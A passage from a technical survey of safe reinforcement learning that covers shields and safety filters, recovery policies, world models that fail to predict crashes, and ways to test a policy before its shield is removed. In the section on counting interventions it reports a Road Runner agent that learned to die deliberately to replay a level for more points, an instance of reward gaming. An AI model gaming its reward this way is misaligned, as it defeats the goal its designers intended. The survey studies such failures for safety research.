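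Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method's in six simulated tasks, and about three times as high on the robot arm. In the block task, results were much worse without the recordings, while stopping all later updates to the critic and recovery policy did less damage. A thousand recorded transitions were enough for good performance, although the main experiments used 20,000.

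The recordings were more useful for detecting danger than for escaping it. In the block task, the recovery policy was already in control for 95 to 98% of violations, and in one maze for 83 to 86%. This fits how the team collected the data, since steering an agent into a wall produces examples of crashes but few of late rescues. The critic may also have detected the danger too late for any rescue. On the robot arm, however, all violations happened before the recovery policy took over, so the critic was the weak point there.

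Recovery RL also keeps the task policy from learning how to recover. When the recovery policy intervenes, the algorithm records the result as if the agent had taken the task policy's proposed action, which is a deliberate use of action aliasing. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task. Relabelling makes sense if the recovery policy stays on, but the task policy learns that dangerous proposals end well.

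*Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021) describes an algorithm that stores each action that takes the agent from a dangerous state back to a safe one. When the agent later proposes an unfamiliar action in a similar state, the algorithm replaces it with the stored action that earned the most reward. This reduced failures in six simulated tasks, but the agent has to enter dangerous states and recover from them first, so the algorithm has nothing to store if a shield keeps the agent out of those states.

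The choice of training runs also affects a learned filter. *FAITH* trains its filter partly on runs of a backup policy. Replacing those runs with runs of the filtered task policy made the system less safe, possibly because the filter's critic then had to evaluate states outside its training data.

### Starting episodes in danger

A simulator can put the agent in a dangerous state as often as needed. In the six-cell example, the agent would learn to step right from a few simulated episodes that start in cell 1 with the shield off, though it would fall in some of them.

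Choosing which states to start from is harder. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) takes them from the agent's own failures. If an episode ends in a crash, the last action was clearly unsafe, and actions taken long before the crash were safe. The actions in between are uncertain, because the agent might still have been able to save itself. A recovery policy trains only on episodes that start from these uncertain states, and it earns a point for every step it survives.

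Its results determine the labels. If it survives for a set number of steps, the action that led to the starting state and all earlier actions are labelled safe. If it fails in several attempts, that action and all later ones are labelled unsafe. Each test starts from the middle of the uncertain stretch and so halves the number of actions left to label, which means 16 uncertain actions need only about four tests. A neural network then learns from the labels which actions to forbid, and these limits guide the agent as it learns the task.

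In simulated mazes, agents with these learned limits earned higher rewards in fewer iterations than agents trained without them. The method needs a function that restores the environment to a chosen state, which a simulator has but a real robot usually lacks. Its labels also depend on how good the recovery policy is. If a poorly trained policy can't escape a state, the method labels that state unrecoverable, and the network may then block actions that lead to it, even though a better policy could have escaped.

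Another error is to practise in states from which recovery is impossible. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) provides a program that tests, in five physics simulators, whether a robot can still recover from a given state. In its experiments, intervening helped only where the robot could still avoid the trap. Some of the states that Gadipudi and colleagues invent for robots with momentum are unrecoverable, because no permitted acceleration would stop the robot in time. The label for those states is only the least bad action available to the filter.

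Restoring a position may not be enough, because danger often depends on speed. *Safety with Agency* (2025) trains a filter to assist human drivers in a racing simulator, where a reset leaves the car standing still on the track. The training program therefore first lets a fast driving policy bring the car up to speed, then uses random and deliberately bad manoeuvres to push it towards the limits of control. The filter needs training in near-catastrophe states as much as an unshielded policy does.

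In most of these systems, a filter or a separate recovery policy gets the practice in near-catastrophe states, and the task policy still lacks it. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) transfers the recovery skill to the task policy. It first trains a recovery controller in simulation to steady a legged robot from widely varied starting positions. During task training, this controller takes over whenever the robot tilts or sinks too far, and the task policy learns to copy the controller's actions, but only from successful rescues.

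Daneshmand and colleagues then switched the recovery controller off. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the policy scored 3,124 points and fell 90 times during the evaluation. A policy trained with the standard algorithm PPO and no recovery controller scored 299 points and fell 939 times. The best version without selective copying scored 1,215 points and fell 460 times, so copying the rescues accounted for much of the improvement. On a model of the Unitree Go1 robot, the policy did worse without the controller. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend keeping it on.

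Ant fell 43 times less often than with PPO while learning the task, but the reduction was only twofold when falls from training the recovery controller were included. A team that reuses the controller for several tasks can spread those extra falls across them. The falls are harmless in a simulator but would matter on a real robot. Daneshmand and colleagues likewise note that collecting offline data involved failures.

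Restarts are easy with language models because the state to restore is just text. *Self-ReSET* (2026) stores passages where a model's reasoning became unsafe, then starts new training runs from them and rewards the model for returning to a safe answer. Since the passages come from the model itself, they show mistakes it makes. The method doesn't store errors from the restarted runs, to keep errors from compounding.

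### World models that leave out the crash

Where no simulator exists, a team can train a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after an action. An agent could then practise near-catastrophes in the model's predictions. But if the model's training data come from shielded driving, they will be missing the same near-catastrophes as the agent's own experience.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) demonstrates this with ordinary traffic recordings, where careful drivers act like a shield by resolving most conflicts before a crash. The researchers gave two existing models, Vista and GEM, scenes from 100 videos of real accidents, each starting half a second before impact, along with the path the car was about to take. Vista predicted a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. When the models missed a collision, most often the car in the predicted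 video left its given path, for instance by stopping, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing, though in one case a van disappeared from the scene.

The researchers then trained a new model on routine driving and 6,194 clips of real crashes, with extra weight on the parts of the image that contain other road users. It predicted the collision in 86% of the scenes. It also predicted collisions in 8% of harmless clips from the same accident footage, but in at most 1% of clips from an ordinary driving data set. The new model differs from Vista and GEM in its training method as well as its data, so the crash videos may not account for all of the improvement.

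The difference affected decisions in a test with a real van and a pedestrian dummy. Each model predicted the outcomes of braking and of driving on, and a scoring rule picked the better action. Once the dummy had entered the van's path, the rule picked braking every time with the new model but only 30% of the time with Vista. Before the dummy moved, it picked braking needlessly in 10% of decisions with the new model and in none with Vista. The test covered only six crossings, and a human drove the van. The researchers used their model to choose between actions, not to train a policy. If a policy were trained inside a model like Vista, driving at a pedestrian would often appear harmless.

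*Prophet*, the world model in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), produced realistic failures on one set of robot-arm recordings even though it was fine-tuned there only on successful demonstrations. For example, the arm stopped short of its target or drifted away after touching an object. These failures may be easier to predict than crashes because they consist largely of movements that also occur in successful runs, whereas safe driving data contain nothing like an impact. The evidence for *Prophet* consists of examples, with no rate to compare with Vista's 9%.

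Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because a model that never predicts a crash is right about almost every ordinary drive. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, also concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish a model's safety, and warns that errors can persist when the system later updates itself.

### Checking invented danger against real danger

Invented states can each be realistic and still be the wrong ones to train on, if the unshielded policy would not reach them. The most direct check is to run the finished policy without its shield in a simulator and compare the states it reaches with those it trained on.

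Gadipudi and colleagues did this for the constant $C$. In the training scenes, the policy's squared violations near obstacles and walls were no larger on average in deployment than on the query states, so the invented query states were at least as demanding as the states the robots met. The query states covered encounters between robots less well, with $C$ as high as 8 for robots without momentum.

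The policy's actions no longer closely matched the filter's in the team of 16 robots, where the root-mean-square difference between them was 5.1 m/s², up from 1.1 m/s² with three robots. The training loss did not indicate this, because both teams used the same policy, with the same loss on the same query states.

Daneshmand and colleagues tested their recovery controllers in a similar way, by starting them from states that a trained policy had driven the robot into. On two of the robots, the controllers recovered in 97 to 100% of cases. On Ant, they recovered in only 70 to 91%, despite being trained from a wide range of starting positions.

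A mismatch of this kind can guide further training. In Gadipudi and colleagues' system, each robot can calculate its share of a constraint violation from what it senses, without running the filter. The researchers plan to use this calculation during deployment to find the states where the policy departs most from the filter's rule, and to query the filter in those states next.

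## Keeping the shield in place at deployment

The remedies so far prepare a policy to run without a shield. A team that never removes its shield doesn't need them, and can argue that the gap in the policy's experience is harmless. In two-player Snake, for example, four policies whose performance differed widely without a shield performed about equally well with one.

### The perfect-filter theorem

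Oh and colleagues formalize this argument. They consider an ordinary learning algorithm that may propose any action, with a perfect filter $\phi$ that stays on during and after training. They prove that if the algorithm finds a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in this filtered environment, then the policy and the filter together are safe and achieve a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's.

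The proof compares two ways of choosing the best action in a state $s$. In the filtered environment, the best proposal is worth

$$\max_{a \in A}\Big[\,r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows the executed action $\phi(s,a)$ and $V$ is the estimated return from there. For an agent that may choose only safe actions, the best one is worth

$$\max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big].$$

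A perfect filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe actions unchanged. The executed action can therefore be any safe action and no other, so maximizing over proposals $a$ gives the same value as maximizing over safe actions. Both problems then have the same update rule for $V$. Each update multiplies any error in $V$ by at most $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge to a single answer, and the best achievable return is the same in both problems.

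In the six-cell example, the agent can only move left or right, and in cell 1 only "right" is safe. A perfect filter executes "right" there whatever the agent proposes, so both proposals have the same value, $0.9 \times 8.1 = 7.29$, and an agent that always proposes "left" in cell 1 is optimal in the filtered environment. On the wet floor, this agent earns 8.02 with the filter, as much as one that proposes "right" in cell 1. Without the filter, it falls whenever it slips, which happens in 5% of episodes. The theorem does not limit how badly a policy can behave without the filter.

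Oh and colleagues assume that every episode starts in the safe set, that the environment and the filter never change, that rewards are bounded, and that a perfect filter exists. Their theorem also describes the end of learning, which a neural network may not reach if its critic is flat or its gradients are blocked.

A perfect filter is the hardest of these to obtain. One that is too cautious still keeps the agent safe, but it can reduce the agent's reward by any amount. For example, if the goal lies behind a gap ten centimetres wider than the robot, a perfect filter would let the robot through with five centimetres to spare on each side, but a filter that requires 7.5 centimetres on each side would never let it reach the goal.

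Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safe-learning tasks. The car drove to a goal among four pillars in one task and followed a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall in the other. Both filters handed control to a learned fallback policy when necessary. The first filter judged each proposed action by a learned estimate of safety. The second simulated the action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could safely come to a stop.

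Across five training runs per task, the simulating filter let no violations through. The estimating filter let some through, but fewer than occurred with constrained policy optimization or unfiltered soft actor-critic. Both filtered agents earned at least as much reward as these baselines, and the agent with the simulating filter earned clearly more on the circle task. However, the violation counts cover only the task training, which lasted 100,000 or 150,000 steps. The fallback policy and safety estimate had already been trained for 2 million steps in simulation, probably with many crashes.

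### Robots that compete behind a filter

*Turning Safety into Competence* (September 2026) extends the theorem to two-player games. If each player has a perfect filter and neither could gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, then neither could gain by switching to another safe policy in the real game. The result doesn't cover an opponent that might make unsafe moves.

In the experiments, four-legged robots tried to reach a touchdown line on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers trained their own policies, called S2C, with a learned filter in place. They trained four kinds of baseline policy without a filter, using other safe-learning methods, and tested these both with and without the same filter. The table covers a version of the game with an attacker and a defender.

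| Training | Wins without filter | Wins with filter | Safe games without filter | Safe games with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Penalty for violations | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| CPO | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Lagrangian method | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| S2C, trained with filter | not tested | 77.5% | not tested | 87.9% |

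Adding the filter only at deployment made three of the four baselines safer, but three of the four won fewer games. In the symmetric version, where both robots attacked, the filter raised safety by up to 22.4 percentage points and changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. The researchers explain that the baseline policies keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter interrupts them often. They call it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, and the results support this for performance. They didn't run the S2C policies without their filter, so the study doesn't measure what those policies failed to learn.

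Even with the filter, S2C robots broke a safety rule in 10 to 12% of simulated games and in 3 of 20 games against a human.

A policy trained without a shield can sometimes adapt to one without retraining. The method in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* plans ahead whenever the policy's next few actions might be unsafe. It copies the policy's action values for nearby states, updates the copy using simulated moves with the shield active, and uses the updated values to pick an action. This can keep a robot from oscillating or getting stuck at the edge of the safe set, which can happen when a shield intervenes only at the last moment. The researchers tested this method only in grid worlds.

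### A shield for longer tasks than the policy trained on

A permanent shield can also protect a policy from gaps in experience that no shield caused. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) combines a learned policy with a backup policy. Before each action, the shield simulates that action and then up to 100 steps of the backup policy. If the backup reaches a state from which it can keep the system safe indefinitely, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately, which is always safe because the previous check confirmed that it can recover from the current state.

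In Bastani's test, a cart had to move slowly to the right while keeping a pole within about nine degrees of upright. The policy trained without a shield in episodes of 200 steps. In tests of that length, it was perfectly safe without a shield, and adding one only reduced the distance the cart covered. In tests of 1,000 steps, its safety rate fell to almost zero without the shield but stayed at 100% with it.

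(Bastani defines the safety rate as the share of visited states that are safe. A policy that is safe for its first 200 steps can't score below 20% over 1,000 steps on that measure, so the near-zero figure probably counts whole runs.)

The policy failed because its training episodes were too short, so the experiment is evidence for keeping a shield on, but not that training behind a shield makes a policy unsafe. Bastani's guarantee also requires an exact model of a system with no randomness.

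### What an unpractised policy does when the shield fails

Suppose a shield stops working for ten control steps. In the earlier quadrotor task, the filter corrected one policy's proposals at about 194 of 200 steps. That policy would almost certainly execute an unsafe action on the first or second step of the outage. A policy that proposes unsafe actions at only 1% of steps would have about a 90% chance of executing none during the outage, if its errors are independent.

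A team that plans to keep its shield permanently therefore still has reason to train the policy to need it less. This can be done with little loss in performance. For the drone that traced a figure of eight, a heavier penalty for corrections barely lowered the score with the filter in place.

### When the shield's model is wrong

A shield computed from estimated probabilities can be too permissive through bad luck. In the earlier four-step task, action A is harmless and action B fails 10% of the time. If the designers try B 20 times, they have a 12% chance of seeing no failures, in which case they may conclude that B is harmless. Their shield would then allow B at every step, however low they set the threshold.

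*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with a range and assumes the worst value in it. After 20 trials without a failure, a 95% range for B's failure rate extends to 17%. If the agent may fail in at most 10% of episodes, the shield prevents it from committing to B. After 1,000 such trials, the range would extend only to 0.4%.

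Their shield also limits the total risk, unlike the earlier shields that applied a threshold to each decision separately. It tracks how much more probability of failure the agent may take on. If B's failure rate is known to be exactly 10% and the limit is 10%, the agent can choose B once. That reaches the limit, so it has to choose A from then on.

In simulated tasks, shields based on simple estimates often missed the required safety level when samples were scarce, while the robust shields met it. Each measurement covered only 15 episodes, so the proof is stronger evidence than the test. The robust shields also reduced rewards at first, and in one version of Pac-Man the researchers couldn't build one from the smallest samples.

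The program collected the samples by trying every action in every state of a simulator, up to 20,000 times each. So the shield needs data on the dangerous actions it keeps the agent from trying.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* covers the harder case where no such simulator exists. Its method recomputes the shield from the agent's training data every 1,000 episodes. In a task where the agent moved around a gravity well, this method cut the share of unsafe episodes after training to 4%, compared with 99% for an unshielded agent.

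In an aircraft task, however, 8.3% of the finished agents' episodes were unsafe, compared with 7.3% for agents with no shield. The researchers explain that the agent found an imperfect route early on. The shield had less data about the alternatives, and this coverage gap led it to rate the early route safer and keep the agent on it.

A shield can also fail to look far enough ahead. In another task, the agent chose between two roads that each took 100 steps, one safe and one more rewarding but risky. Shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead let it take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps, no episodes were unsafe.

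Learning can make a filter less sensitive to some changes in its surroundings. In a quadrotor experiment in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), changing the shape of the obstacles lowered the success rate by more than 13 percentage points with a hand-designed barrier filter, but by at most two points with learned filters.

### Late checks, bad sensors and slow computers

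Even a shield with an exact model and perfect sensors can intervene too late. Suppose the car heading for the cliff is moving at 20 m/s and its shield checks ten times a second. The car travels two metres between checks, so it may pass a check 41 metres from the edge, where it can still stop, and be too close to stop by the next check at 39 metres.

*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) measures this effect in simulation. A filter that intervened only at the exact boundary kept 5 to 11 of 100 runs safe, depending on the time between checks. One that intervened a step earlier kept 67 to 89 safe. Oh and colleagues' perfect filter avoids the problem by definition, because it checks whether the next state will still be in the safe set.

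Sensor errors can use up a shield's margin. If the car's sensor overstates the distance to the cliff by 8 metres, a shield set to brake at 50 metres still stops the car in time. If the error is 15 metres, the shield brakes at 35 metres and the car goes over the edge at about 7 m/s. A policy with plenty of practice would do no better if it relied on the same sensor. Practice helps when the policy has another source of information, such as a camera, or when the car detects the fault and switches the shield off.

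Old sensor readings have a similar effect. The real humanoid robot in *FAITH* chose an action 50 times a second but received only ten laser scans a second, so it made about five decisions on each scan. At 1 m/s, a robot moves ten centimetres between scans. The researchers didn't measure how delays or sensor noise affected safety.

Computing time becomes a problem as teams grow. The filter that Gadipudi and colleagues used takes 16.9 milliseconds with 20 robots. If that time kept growing at the rate they saw between 3 and 20 robots, it would fill the whole 50 milliseconds between decisions at about 33 robots, not counting the time to collect every robot's position.

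In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a central filter for all cars at a roundabout became too slow at 20 vehicles. The researchers replaced it with a small filter for each car that considered only nearby vehicles. As the number of cars increased to 50, the small filter's average computing time rose only from 3.3 to 8.0 milliseconds. Both versions prevented every collision, and the small filters reduced average speed by at most 5%. This weakens the case for removing a shield to save computing time, at least where each vehicle can obtain information about its neighbours.

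Bastani suggests treating a check that takes too long as a failed one and switching to the backup policy. A slow computer then reduces performance instead of safety, as long as the backup runs fast enough.

### Pushed outside the safe set

If a gust or a shove pushes the agent out of the safe set, a filter that looks for the nearest safe action may find none. The task policy can't be expected to help, because it has never been outside the safe set. A recovery policy can take over if it has trained in such states.

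In *FAITH*, the filter itself learns what to do. The designers define a harm function $H(s)$, which is positive in unsafe states and larger for worse violations. A safety critic estimates the worst harm that will ever occur if the agent takes action $a$ now and acts as safely as possible afterwards:

$$Q_H(s,a) = \max\Big\{H(s),\; \min_{a'} Q_H(s',a')\Big\}.$$

If this value is zero or less, the agent can still avoid all harm. The filter is a neural network that changes each proposed action as little as possible while keeping the critic's estimate at or below zero. Its training gives predicted harm far more weight than the size of the change, so when every action leads to some harm, the filter outputs one close to the least harmful.

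In simulation, the researchers pushed a humanoid robot near an area that represented a person. Entering the area counted as unsafe, but falling didn't. The robot stayed out of the area in 21.5% of episodes without a filter, 85.5% with *FAITH*, and 84.5% with the best simple barrier filter. The difference between the two filters could be due to chance. In the episodes where every method failed, the robot's average intrusion was 25 centimetres without a filter and 15 with *FAITH*. When a push was too strong, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the person.

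### Learned filters need dangerous examples too

A safety critic can only learn which actions cause harm from examples of harm or near-harm. *FAITH* gets these examples early in training, when its filter changes almost nothing and the agent's mistakes happen and enter the replay buffer. The filter then needs the dangerous experience that the policy would otherwise have needed.

Sometimes running a backup policy, which tries only to limit harm, adds further examples. Without them, safety in a simple task with a moving point fell from 100% to an average of 83.9% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 27.9 points. Those figures fit two perfectly safe runs and one that was safe only about half the time, a failure that a team training a single filter could easily miss. In a task with a simulated car, average safety fell from 100% to 97.7%. The researchers didn't test discarding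 old unsafe transitions from the buffer, so the benefit of keeping them is less certain.

A learned shield can also face a danger absent from its data, as the Road Runner blocker did when the agent found a new way to die. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, accept that each such mistake will happen once and try to keep it from happening again. Their shield starts as an empty table. Whenever an action proves catastrophic in some state, the program adds that state-action pair to the table and blocks it from then on.

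They tested this in a grid where an agent walked to a goal and lava covered some of the tiles in about 6% of episodes. The agent couldn't see the lava, but it received a code for the current arrangement. With the table, the agent never repeated a mistake and soon learned the best route. The same learning algorithm without a shield usually learned to stand still, because repeated penalties made any movement look bad. When ten agents shared one table, they learned the best route about ten times as fast as agents with separate tables.

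The method depends on knowing which action was the mistake. A car that goes over a cliff may have been impossible to save long before its last action. Shperberg and colleagues avoid this problem by telling the agent whenever it takes a catastrophic action. They suggest that, in practice, a simulator or human investigators could trace the cause after an accident.

The table also blocks only exact repeats. The grid has about $2 \times 10^{25}$ possible arrangements of lava, so the table will almost never contain a rare one. In a continuous environment, such as a road, practically every state is new. The shield would need a neural network to generalize from past accidents, and Shperberg and colleagues warn that such a network could block safe actions or let an agent repeat a mistake.

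## Testing a policy before its shield is removed

A team that still wants to remove its shield has to find out whether the policy can act safely without it. The easiest evidence to get is in the training logs, which already record how often the shield intervened.

### Counting interventions

If a shield blocks only catastrophic actions, its intervention rate equals the rate at which the agent attempts them. For the Pong agent, this was about one per 100 episodes. Saunders and colleagues interpret this as the rate at which the agent would have caused catastrophes without blocking.

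Given the same random events, a frozen policy behaves identically with and without its shield until the first blocked action. If the shield blocks everything that could lead to a catastrophe, the share of episodes with an intervention is an upper limit on the share that would end in catastrophe without the shield. Under that condition, a thousand episodes with no intervention are as strong evidence of safety as a thousand safe episodes without a shield, and collecting them doesn't risk a catastrophe.

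Most policies do trigger their shields, however, and the shield then blocks each action before anyone can observe what would have followed. Suppose a policy proposes a blocked action at 0.1% of steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps. If it can recover from 99% of these mistakes, it will fail in about 1% of episodes without the shield. If it can recover from only 10%, it will fail in about 59%. The intervention rate is 0.1% in both cases. It is also measured only in states the shield allowed, and outside those states the policy may propose dangerous actions at every step.

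A count of interventions also leaves out whatever the shield misses. In Road Runner, dying at the right moment on Level 1 lets the player repeat part of the level, which earned the agent more points than going on to Level 2. The agent learned to move along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for its pursuer. An early blocker didn't prevent these deaths, so they would not appear in the count.

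### Running the same episodes with and without the shield

A more direct test is to run the frozen policy through the same simulated episodes with and without the shield. When Yang and colleagues did this for agents trained with a filter but no penalty, success fell from 98.8% with the filter to 38.7% without it.

Comparing runs episode by episode gives more information than comparing two averages. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison between two versions of a walking policy in 119,920 matched runs, which deliberately included extra risky terrain. The newer version had 346 fewer failures, because it avoided 681 of the older version's failures but failed in 335 runs that the older one survived. Comparing matched runs with and without a shield would likewise separate the episodes that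 succeeded only because of the shield from those that failed because of it, for example when it stopped a robot in front of a gap the robot could have passed.

Paired runs can reveal a weakness only if the episodes trigger it. In the six-cell example, paired runs on a dry floor would show no fault, but adding a disturbance by wetting the floor would expose the falls.

The disturbance should be one the policy has not trained with. Yang and colleagues ran a test with noise whose standard deviation was 20% of the robot's top speed. With the filter removed, agents trained with both filter and penalty did almost as well as in the noise-free version. But these agents had also trained with noise, so the result is weak evidence about how they would handle an unfamiliar push.

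### Starting tests in danger

Restarting an agent in near-catastrophe states can test its policy as well as train it. If the six-cell agent starts in cell 1, it falls half the time, so ten such tests have a 99.9% chance of exposing the fault that a thousand ordinary runs did not reveal.

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) automates the choice of starting states. A program searches for a sequence of actions that completes the task, and backs up whenever it reaches an unsafe state. Boundary states are the states on the successful path where the program had to back up. The agent can still avoid failure from a boundary state, but at least one action may lead to a state from which every policy fails. The program replays the path up to a boundary state, then hands control to the agent.

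The program also starts tests slightly before and after each boundary state, and tries every short sequence of actions on the way to that state. With two possible actions and three steps, that makes eight tests per boundary state. The program leaves out positions from which even a perfect agent would fail.

When outcomes are random, the search has to repeat each action to find the rare ones. To have a 90% chance of seeing an outcome at least once, it needs 22 repetitions if the outcome's probability is 10%, and about 2,300 if it is 0.1%. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that a path that solves the task may be hard to find, and that the search's boundary states may not include every dangerous situation.

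*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects starting states that expose typical weaknesses of any policy, so a team can reuse them to test the next one. But a shield-trained policy may have untypical weaknesses. It can perform very well everywhere except in a narrow band of states that ordinary agents practise in regularly.

Restarts measure how well a policy handles dangerous states, but not how often it reaches them. The six-cell agent fails half of its restarts in cell 1, but only one in 39 ordinary episodes on the wet floor.

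### Checking the shield's rule state by state

A policy can also be tested without moving the robot, by computing its action in a given state and measuring how far that action breaks the shield's rule. Gadipudi and colleagues did this for 75 trained policies, both in the states each policy reached without its shield and in the near-collision states they had invented for training. The table shows root-mean-square violations for three kinds of policy, all for robots that set their velocity directly and cross an arena with four obstacles.

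| Policy | Violation in reached states | Violation in invented states | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled from the filter, 5 robots | 0.05 m/s | 0.05 m/s | 0.7% |
| CBF-RL, 3 robots | 0.04 m/s | 0.81 m/s | 22% |
| SAC, 3 robots | 0.13 m/s | 0.78 m/s | 100% |

In the states it reached, the CBF-RL policy broke the rule slightly less than the distilled policy, yet it collided about 30 times as often. One reason could be that an average over a whole run hides short mistakes. Suppose a robot exceeds the permitted approach speed by 0.5 m/s at ten of 1,000 steps. The root mean square of the excess over the run is only 0.05 m/s. The robot avoids a collision if the ten steps are far apart, because each takes it at most 2.5 centimetres into its 7.5-centimetre margin and it then backs out. If they come in a row as it approaches a wall, it hits the wall on the fourth step.

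A running total that gives recent violations more weight captures this difference. For robots of this kind, Gadipudi and colleagues prove that a collision can happen only after the total exceeds the margin, and in their audit it did so before all 724 collisions. The highest total in a run is therefore a better warning sign than the average violation.

The invented states clearly separate the distilled policy from the other two, but they don't explain why SAC collided so much more often than CBF-RL. CBF-RL's robots probably collided less because they seldom attempted the crossing. The check also needs a graded rule, such as a control barrier function, to measure the size of violations. With a shield that only permits or forbids actions, it can only count them.

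### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy completes $n$ independent test episodes without a failure. If its true failure probability is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 1,800 collision-free episodes of Gadipudi and colleagues are thus consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.17%. They cover six settings, with three training runs per setting and 100 episodes per run. The bound rises to 1% for a single setting and to 3% for a single trained policy. The 3% bound is the appropriate one for a team that deploys one of these policies in one setting.

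Supporting a claim that a policy fails at most once in a million episodes takes 3 million episodes without a failure. If one episode fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. At 50 seconds each, 3 million episodes would take a real robot almost five years. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical car company for which one crash outweighs 100 million miles of good driving. By the same formula, the company would need 300 million miles without a crash before it could justify releasing the car.

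The bound applies only to the conditions from which the team drew its tests. If deployment makes some of them up to five times as common (a coverage constant $C$ of 5), the bound after 1,800 clean episodes rises to 0.83%. If deployment brings conditions that the tests never included, no bound holds. The trials must also be independent, because a thousand runs through the same ten obstacle layouts may provide little more evidence than ten runs would.

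### Learning from weaker agents where to look

Uesato and colleagues reduce the number of tests by choosing starting conditions in which the agent is likely to fail. A good agent provides almost no examples of failure. Their simulated humanoid, whose task was to stay standing, fell once in about 110,000 episodes, although its whole training had taken only about 300,000. They therefore trained a neural network on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. The network takes the starting condition $x$ and the stage of training, and predicts the probability of failure $f(x)$.

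The program draws random starts (1,000 for a simulated racing car, 10,000 for the humanoid) and runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. It repeats this until the agent fails.

To estimate how often the agent fails, it uses importance sampling, which tests risky starts more often and then corrects for having done so. If $P(x)$ is the normal probability of a start, the program picks it with probability

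$$q(x) \propto P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

and counts each failure as $P(x)/q(x)$ of a failure. Suppose 1% of starts are hard, with a predicted risk of 25%, and the rest have a predicted risk of 0.01%. About a third of the tests will then use hard starts, and each failure there counts as 0.03 of a failure.

The table gives the median amount of testing needed to find a failure across five agents, and the amount needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

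| Episodes needed | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, random tests | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, guided tests | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate, random tests | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate, guided tests | 750 | 15,000 |

The median speed-up in finding a failure was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Using the guided estimates, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as a random choice from the 36. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the latest version was not necessarily the best.

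The predictor can overstate every risk tenfold without harm, since only the relative risks matter. But if it misses a kind of danger, the program will rarely test starts that lead to that danger, and its estimate will usually be too low. Retrying only the starts that had caused failures in training was a poor substitute for using the predictor. One humanoid had learned to handle all of those starts but still failed from others.

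The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Shielded training produces no failures to learn from, only a log of blocked attempts. A predictor trained on that log could learn where the policy triggers its shield, but not whether the policy would recover without it. A team could save copies of the policy during training and collect failures by running them without the shield in a simulator. But shielded training never corrects what the policy does past the shield's boundary, so that behavior may change arbitrarily from one copy to the next, and an early copy's failures may predict the final policy's poorly.

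### Newer methods and the missing failures

He and colleagues train their risk model on runs of the policy they are improving. Their walking robot's original policy failed about once in 2,800 runs, so collecting 100 failures through random testing would have taken about 280,000 runs. With guided tests, they estimated the policy's failure rate from about 120,000 runs.

They also tested a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. From 50 guided trials, they estimated failure rates of 11.2% for the original system (95% interval 6.2 to 16.7%) and 3.7% for the improved one (1.3 to 6.6%). The correction weights were so uneven that, by a standard measure, the 50 trials were equivalent to about 12 equally weighted ones. They used the same risk model to select the training scenarios, decide which of two policies was in control, and choose the tests, so a danger the model underestimates may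 be rare in both training and testing.

Other methods guide the test while it runs. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) adapted the sampling to the system's current state and estimated the probability of failure more accurately than standard methods did on four simulated systems.

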